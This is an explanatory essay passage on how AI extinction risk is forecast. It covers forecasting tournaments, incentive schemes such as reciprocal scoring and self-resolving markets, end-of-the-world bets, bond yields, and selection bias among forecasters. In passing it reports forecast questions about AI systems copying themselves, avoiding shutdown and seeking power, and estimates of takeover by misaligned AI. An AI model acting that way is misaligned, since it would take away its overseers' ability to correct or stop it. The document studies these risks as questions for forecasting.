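Superforecasters said they would raise their estimate from 0.225% to 1% if they were certain that this kind of AI would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate would be 6% under the same assumption. Removing the disagreement about arrival therefore reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement remains.

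An arrival well before 2070 would also leave more time for a disaster before 2100. The survey did not ask about this, but when it extended the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters' answer rose to 3%. So their surprise at the speed of AI could justify an estimate several times higher than their 2022 estimate, and perhaps more than ten times higher.

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what AI would do once it arrived. Someone who misjudged benchmarks might also misjudge this, but a forecast about a mathematics test is weak evidence either way. The experts' more accurate benchmark forecasts therefore lend only weak support to their 6% forecast. Four related test results can show that one group had a better idea of how fast AI was improving, but they provide very little evidence about whether highly capable AI is dangerous.

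Another study makes it even harder to explain the disagreement by different expectations about progress. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by the same year differed by a factor of more than 100.

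### Looking for a question that would change people's minds

The institute set up this adversarial collaboration to find out why the XPT participants had disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

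The groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

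Participants could summarize each other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. Tiredness is also a poor explanation, at least for people who put in 80 hours.

Their main task was to find cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%.

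The skeptics' answers help explain why even a good question was expected to narrow the gap so little. They were 99% sure the answer would be "no", and if they are consistent, a "no" should lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. The concerned participants would become less worried after a "no", because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

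Averages like this can hide a large change in the forecast if the less likely answer turns out to be true. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. The institute calculated that, for at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

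The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems do what their developers intend. The skeptics' were about whether new lethal technologies would appear, or whether AI systems would try to gain power in harmful ways. The skeptics found arguments with many steps unconvincing but said demonstrations would shift their views. The break-in at Hugging Face would not necessarily have done so, since it was apparently not an attempt to gain power. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term effects of AI on the economy made little difference to either side, which is another reason not to expect benchmark results to settle the dispute.

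The groups disagreed most about how the future would unfold after AI became very capable. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Many of the skeptics thus considered AI dangerous but expected the danger to arrive centuries later, too late for anyone alive today to check their forecasts.

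Readers of the study disagreed about how to interpret the skeptics' failure to change their minds. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably not strong enough. Others replied that the institute had chosen these people because they were skeptical, and that several of the concerned participants had records at least as good. One of the two experts among the skeptics thought the result was still informative, because people who start out skeptical can discover flaws in their reasoning. It is, but much less so than the same result from superforecasters picked at random. The concerned group produced a similar result, since the institute had chosen its members for being worried and most of them stayed worried.

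The institute has since tried another way of finding useful questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, then used their answers to write 75 questions about events that could affect beliefs about AI risk. With better questions, we might learn sooner which side understands AI better. But people still have to agree beforehand on what each answer would imply about the risk of catastrophe, and the 22 participants mostly didn't.

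### How forecasts have changed since 2025

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has also run monthly surveys of what computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public expect from AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether they change their minds as AI improves.

Experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact, and superforecasters have raised theirs more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised the level they expected AI to reach by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters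 raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

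It soon looked as if some of these forecasts might prove too low. The survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest task that AI could complete with that reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

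Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, but they were also more optimistic about AI in general. About 70% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. These figures don't show how their estimates of extinction have changed, because a person can think that AI will probably do good and still see a small chance of catastrophe.

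The choice of experts can affect a forecast as much as anything the experts learn. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The panel's experts gave 2% in 2026, after four years in which AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected. The two groups contain different people, and the XPT's experts may have been unusually worried. The drop could therefore reflect a change in who answered rather than experts growing less concerned.

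The wording of the panel's question about artificial general intelligence also needs care, because the question is about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed the answers to another question about what people would later judge.

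More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is more closely related to views on extinction than accuracy over three years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by about 1.09 to 1.

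## Ways to reward forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so economists and forecasting researchers have looked for rewards that forecasters can collect beforehand. Such rewards remove the incentive to report a probability of zero, but they have to depend on something other than the outcome, such as other people's forecasts or a market price. Any bias in that substitute will carry over to the forecasts.

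### Predicting the other team

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Even on a question about the next century, forecasters can learn their scores within days.

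Rewarding forecasters for agreeing may not lead to honest forecasts. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful modeling, and expect to reach the same number that way, they can win only by doing it too.

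This argument requires careful people to arrive at the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Karger and colleagues assume in their formal model that each forecaster receives independent information centered on the truth, so individual errors tend to cancel out. If everyone's information were wrong in the same direction, they would all win prizes for agreeing on a wrong answer.

Forecasters may also want to ignore good evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. Organizers can keep team membership anonymous to stop friends on different teams from coordinating their answers.

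In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. At random, some competed for a bonus based on the outcomes and others for a bonus based on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better:

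| Group | Best estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Either incentive was better than none, and the two worked about equally well for best estimates. When participants also had to say how uncertain they were, those scored against outcomes did somewhat better.

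The experiment shows that a good panel can stand in for outcomes on questions like these. But the superforecasters had earned their places on the panel by forecasting checkable events, and they were also the most accurate group on these ten questions. Nobody has comparable evidence that any panel is accurate about extinction.

A second study applied the method to questions that nobody could check directly. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low rank they gave to banning only large gatherings. There was weaker support for the single policy they ranked highest, a three-week stay-at-home order, although governments rarely imposed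 one as strict as the forecasters had in mind.

The same forecasters also estimated total deaths, which people could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. Their median for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had already died by late September. Independent teams can therefore agree and still share a large error.

Dishonesty was a smaller problem. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, but they put the average difference at only 15%. A distortion of that size would hardly matter when experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight.

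### Who is on the panel

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. This result could arise even if the lower estimates were no more accurate. If people assume that others think much as they do, participants whose own views are near the median will predict it best. If the median is 1%, nobody can be more than one percentage point below it, but some people can be 20 points above, so the worst predictors will mostly be people with high estimates.

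In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend shadowing, which means pairing every long-range question with one about the other team's forecasts. They consider the second question an imperfect proxy and would trust it only where it reduces random variation or bias in the forecasts, or helps predict outcomes that people can check. Organizers could see whether forecasts of extinction itself had become more stable, but not whether they had become more accurate.

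Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings, but they doubt it can work for AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other. They doubt the first assumption because so little evidence bears on the question. The second became harder to defend once the XPT published its medians, because a forecaster in a later tournament can start from those numbers and expect everyone else to do the same.

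Suppose Priya believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other team to start from a published median of 0.4% and move only a tenth of the way toward her view. Her best forecast of their median is then 1.36%. Readers who take that as her opinion will be misled, because it reflects the old median more than her own belief. If several tournaments in a row produce similar numbers, the agreement could look like growing knowledge even though forecasters are mostly repeating earlier results.

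Reciprocal scoring removes the incentive to say zero, but the answer it rewards depends on who is on the panel. In the XPT, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' median, and organizers can't check which panel is right.

### Truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer to a question and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The method doesn't require a panel of proven forecasters.

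Suppose an organizer asks AI researchers whether they are worried about extinction. Everyone initially thinks the share who are worried is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Worried researchers take their own worry as a sign that the share is high, so on average they expect it to be 67%. Unworried researchers expect 50%. If the true share is 80%, worry is more common than either group predicted, and the people who said they were worried earn the points. If it is 40%, the people who said they weren't worried earn them.

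Worried researchers think there is a two-in-three chance that the share of researchers who are worried is 80%, while unworried researchers think there is a three-in-four chance that it is 40%. Each group expects its own honest answer to be surprisingly common, so honesty is the best strategy.

The method assumes many respondents who begin with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided and who treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

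More honesty would help if researchers were exaggerating or hiding their fears, but it would not show them whether the fears were justified. If 80% of researchers were worried because of the same mistake, the truth serum would reward them for saying they were worried.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also pay people without waiting for the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one in which people make forecasts in turn, each seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then replaces the outcome, and people earn money if they moved the market's probability toward it.

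If someone moves the probability from *a* to *b*, and the market closes at *c*, the payment is

*c* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

Suppose Maya raises the probability from 10% to 20%. If the market closes at 30%, she earns 0.125 units. If later forecasters reject her view and the market closes at 10%, she loses 0.037 units.

A forecaster who knew who would forecast next might try to mislead that person. The design avoids this by comparing each forecast only with a much later one, made by someone who has seen a lot of other evidence. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because nobody comes far enough after them. If Maya believes 20%, she should expect better-informed people to end up at 20% on average, so she does best by reporting 20%.

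The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and has some information of their own, which must be independent of everyone else's given the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets rest on much the same assumptions, except for the requirement that everyone has at least a minimum amount of information. They had not yet tested the design on people, and called doing so the most important next step.

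These assumptions fit extinction forecasts poorly. People who started with the same beliefs and reasoned as assumed would come to agree after hearing each other's forecasts, but XPT participants talked for four months and hardly changed their minds. Many AI researchers also rely on the same papers and arguments, so each additional forecast may add little independent information.

Honesty is not the only stable outcome either. If everyone expects the market to close at 5%, nobody gains by saying anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues pay only for changes to the forecast, so people who repeat the previous number earn nothing. This makes the outcome less appealing but can't rule it out.

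Organizers could more simply run an ordinary market and settle it at its last price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a bubble without a fundamental value, since traders are betting only on what other traders will pay. The paper mentions a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which the organizers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices turned out to be correct for about 75% of the results. But the traders had believed that the results would determine their payments, so their success is no evidence that a market would work if traders knew the outcomes wouldn't affect what they were paid.

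### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect afterward, so they have to be paid in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

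To find the probability at which such a bet breaks even, let *X* be the payment now, *Y* the repayment after *T* years and *p* the chance that the world ends first. Suppose a person values a dollar to spend today as much as (1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars, after inflation, that they are certain to be alive to spend in *T* years. The payment now is then worth *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ in later dollars, and the expected repayment is (1 − *p*)*Y*. The two are equal when

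*p* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ/*Y*

The person who pays first gains from the bet if they think the risk is lower than this, and the person who pays later gains if they think it is higher. For Caplan and Yudkowsky, *T* is 13 years. The table includes two later bets, both with Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI to cause extinction soon. Each of the three bets doubles the money:

| Annual rate *r* | Caplan and Yudkowsky, 13 years | Grilo and Colbourn, 3.7 years | Caplan and Colbourn, about 4 years |
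|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% | 27% |

The same bet could mean that Yudkowsky thought the risk was above 50% or only above 6%. At a real interest rate of 5.5% a year, $100 would double in 13 years without any bet, so the break-even probability is about zero. Caplan sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

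Even the table may make the bet seem more informative than it is. If both people can borrow and lend freely, their beliefs about doom should not affect whether they bet. For Caplan, a government bond would also be worthless after the end of the world, so he should choose whichever pays more if the world survives. For Yudkowsky, a bank loan has the same advantage as the bet, since no bank would be left to collect. Whatever they believe about doom, someone in his position should choose the bank if it lends at 3% after inflation, and Caplan's money if the alternative is a credit card that charges 15%.

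Beliefs about doom should have more effect on how much people borrow in total. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and thinks they would be if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain the world will end within a few years, but it has little force against more common estimates. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years lowers the expected cost of a ten-year loan by only about one percentage point a year, which wouldn't make an expensive loan attractive. People who think they can reduce the risk may also prefer to spend their money on that.

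People can also have unusual motives for making these bets. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to mention that the bet was an attempt to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Colbourn agreed to pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn could already borrow at about 10% a year, so a €10,000 loan would have cost him about €14,200 to repay. He said he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and he also thought the money would do more good before the danger than after it.

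In 2026, Caplan bet $250 against $500, adjusted for inflation and due on January 1, 2030. If he wins, he will double his money in less than four years, a real return of at least about 19% a year. He considers this a much better deal than his first bet, but says believers in AI doom should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

Whoever pays first must also trust the other person to repay. If the other person would repay with probability *d* in a surviving world, the bet is worthwhile for the first payer only when the risk is below 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ/(*dY*). With *r* at 2% a year, a one in ten chance of default would lower Caplan's limit in the first bet from 35% to 28%. Default is a particular worry here because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

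Making the pessimist set the repayment aside to guarantee it defeats the purpose of the bet. A person who locks up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if they had never bet. Colbourn was willing to bet far larger sums but had trouble finding a way to guarantee repayment. He considered using his house as security, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

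People who disagree about AI can use ordinary bets if both would survive the outcome. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that the world economy has changed dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill bet the economist Benjamin Moll $10,000 against $40,000 that economic growth would become very fast. MacAskill should expect to profit if he thinks the chance of this is above 20%, counting only futures in which someone survives to pay.

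Advance payment gives pessimists their money whether or not the catastrophe happens, but it can't ensure that they get credit for a correct forecast. Caplan can add two more wins to his record if humans are still here in 2030, but if they aren't, nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky or Colbourn with having been right.

### Places in a refuge

An ordinary contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to the winner, so its price can't measure the risk. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, has suggested trading tickets to a refuge where some people could survive, because the tickets would become more valuable in a disaster.

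Suppose a ticket guarantees a place in a well-stocked bunker for the next ten years. Buyers would pay $1 million for the place once a disaster had begun, and the ticket sells for $1,000 today. They are therefore acting as if the chance of needing it were about 0.1%. Traders who thought the danger was greater could buy tickets and sell them at a profit when others became worried, or use them if the disaster came.

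The price of a ticket to the refuge also depends on how much buyers would pay to survive, which nobody knows. Comparing the prices of two tickets would partly avoid this problem. If a ticket valid only in an AI disaster cost a quarter as much as one valid in any disaster, that would suggest buyers thought AI accounted for about a quarter of the danger, provided the refuge worked equally well in every kind of disaster.

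That condition is unlikely to hold for AI. A bunker might protect people from nuclear fallout or a pandemic, but an AI system that could kill everyone outside might also be able to kill everyone inside. If no refuge could help, a ticket would be worthless even to somebody certain that the catastrophe was coming. Refuge markets can therefore measure the risk of disasters that some ticket holders would survive, but, like scoring rules, they leave out disasters that nobody would survive.

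### Interest rates

Buying a bond is also a bet on survival, because the bond pays only if somebody is alive to collect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected advanced AI to arrive soon would already be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who think they may soon be dead have less reason to save. So do people who expect explosive economic growth, because an extra dollar will matter less to them once they are rich. If enough people save less and borrow more for either reason, interest rates rise. A standard approximation is

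*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, growth of 30% a year would push the real interest rate above 30%. Long-term US government bonds were paying only about 1% to 2% above inflation at the time. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were not expecting either kind of transformation soon.

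This is good evidence about what investors expected if their expectations were extreme. It is much weaker evidence about moderate risks of extinction, as the effect on a 30-year bond shows:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Increase in the annual interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 8 percentage points |

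Government borrowing, central banks and the age of the population can all move interest rates by more than a third of a percentage point. So bond prices could be evidence that investors don't expect near-certain doom, but we can't use them to determine whether investors put the risk at 10% or at zero.

Investors could also be wrong, and traders who expect doom have less incentive than usual to correct them. These traders can sell long-term bonds and profit if others become worried and rates rise, but they make no profit if nobody else becomes worried before the end. Traders who expect explosive growth don't have this problem, because they would be alive to benefit when rates rose. Market prices are therefore probably a better guide to the chance of a boom than to the chance of extinction.

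The effect of AI on saving is also uncertain. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, so that they own investments when their wages disappear, which would push interest rates down. Some older evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe reduces saving, as Chow and colleagues describe. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans tended to save less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater, but his comparison covered only a few decades, in which much else changed.

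*The curve of AI death* argues that prediction markets on AI risk itself would be better than inferring the risk from the bond market. Its author opened several on Manifold, with different deadlines, to show how the risk changes over time. These markets concern outcomes that are easier to check than extinction, so using them to estimate extinction risk again depends on how closely smaller disasters are related to extinction.

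In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect either a catastrophe or an economic boom, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a sign that investors lowered their forecasts of growth, came to think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. The fall can't show which, and it might also have happened because investors had expected even more impressive models.

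## How forecasters come to be believed or dismissed

Since nobody can check forecasts of extinction, people mostly judge them by who makes them. But the public hears from forecasters who chose to work on the subject, agreed to answer when asked, and said something people remembered, so these forecasters are not a random sample of everyone with an opinion.

### Who takes up the subject

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who estimate AI risk tend to lean toward high estimates before they start. Many become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment in AI safety.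 They also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting.

Selection into a field can produce a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that out of 100 computer science graduates, 80 put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 20 put it at 30%. If half of the worried graduates go into AI safety and only one in 20 of the others do, the field gains ten people who say 30% and four who say 1%. The median estimate among these new entrants is 30%.

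The ten worried people could still be right. People who think smoking is deadly are probably more likely than others to study lung cancer, and they are right about smoking. But the ten people's agreement is weak evidence, because they agreed before they entered the field. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a few elections would expose a bias shared by a community of election forecasters, while forecasters of AI extinction face no such test.

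The same difficulty affects warnings from inside AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses that Hubinger and others who raised the alarm in September 2026 were "the people doing the work" rather than outside critics. Such people may know things that outsiders don't, but they also chose to work there. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Either inside knowledge or self-selection could explain the gap.

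Universities may have filtered people in the opposite direction. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic AI researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. Someone who talked mainly about the distant dangers of AI would probably have found it harder to build an academic career. Academics remain somewhat more cautious, though few can now name a task they are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

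Superforecasters were also selected in a way that probably lowers their estimates. They earned the title mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and most things change little in most years. Ignoring a radical change that has a 1% chance of happening each year will almost never hurt a forecaster's record, but that change is more likely than not to happen within 78 years. A habit of expecting little change could therefore help people become superforecasters and then mislead them about 2100. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

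Skilled forecasters also disagree. In September 2022, while the XPT was under way, Samotsvety, a small group with one of the best team records in competitive forecasting, published an average estimate of about 25% for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the same year. A takeover might not kill anyone, but even if only half of takeovers killed that many people, Samotsvety's estimate would imply a chance of about 12.5%, roughly six times the superforecasters' figure.

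Both groups had excellent records on short-run questions, so we can't use those records to choose between their estimates. Several of Samotsvety's members were active in effective altruism, unlike most of the XPT's superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but it could also have arisen because Samotsvety's members had thought more about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates might be too high and set aside the reasons why they might be too low. Their principle about the burden of proof justifies scrutinizing high estimates closely, but not assuming that most errors are overestimates.

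### Who answers the surveys

A survey of a whole profession can capture the views of people who never speak in public, but only if they reply. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

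In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano proposed a way to estimate how much nonresponse could have skewed the survey's results. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones, the true share would be about 18%, which is much lower but still a substantial minority. Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

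AI Impacts has good reasons to think that the bias is much smaller than it could be. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the organizers paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so not many can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a long-standing worry about AI can't be responsible for the result.

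That test can't detect researchers who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents had stayed away because of their opinions. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving 5% or more would fall only from half to about 46%.

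Other differences were small or worked in the opposite direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person invited and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

The most direct test is to pursue the people who didn't answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Müller and Bostrom tried this in an early survey about when human-level AI would arrive. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by email and got three answers. The researchers had feared that non-respondents would expect human-level AI unusually late, but none of the three did. Three answers are too few to settle much, though, and they concerned when AI would arrive rather than how dangerous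 it would be.

Response rates can be far lower than 15%. AI Impacts notes that O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey of AI researchers, but only 4% of the people they contacted responded. Only 3% of those respondents named existential risk when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most. Both surveys could still be accurate, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

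*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys may over-represent researchers with high hopes for the field. Self-selected audiences can be even less representative. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question wording and two more years of AI progress.

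In the most recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Differences in response rates can easily produce a narrow majority. If supporters of a slowdown were one and a half times as likely to reply as opponents, 55% support among respondents would mean only 45% support among everyone invited.

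### Remembering the people who were right

After a surprising event, people look for someone who predicted it, and they usually find someone. Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold prediction. Ten are skilled and are right half the time, while the other 990 are guessing and are right 5% of the time. On average, five skilled forecasters and 49.5 guessers will be right, so only about 9% of the people celebrated for their foresight have any skill.

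A correct call is still good evidence of skill. It is ten times as likely from a skilled forecaster as from a guesser, and it raises the chance that someone is skilled from 1% to 9%. But skill is so rare at the start that most successes are luck. More successes help quickly, provided that the predictions are independent and that nobody hides the failures:

| Correct predictions in a row | Skilled forecasters | Guessers | Share who are skilled |
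|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 91% |

People rarely see failed forecasts. If every forecaster makes three predictions and the public celebrates anyone who gets at least one right, only about 6% of the forecasters it celebrates will be skilled.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are the researchers most often credited with foreseeing deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which they had pursued for decades while most of their field preferred other methods. They had technical reasons to expect neural networks to succeed, and they did much of the work that proved them right. So the chance that they were merely lucky is surely lower than 91%, even though many other researchers devoted their careers to approaches that failed and are now forgotten.

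Someone can be good at recognizing a promising method without being good at judging whether its products will kill people. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were all right about neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea. Their success with neural networks is therefore no reason to trust one side over the other about extinction.

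### Counting the prophecies that failed

Some people list the preachers, economists and scientists who predicted the end of the world, point out that every one of them was wrong, and conclude that the people who fear AI will be wrong too.

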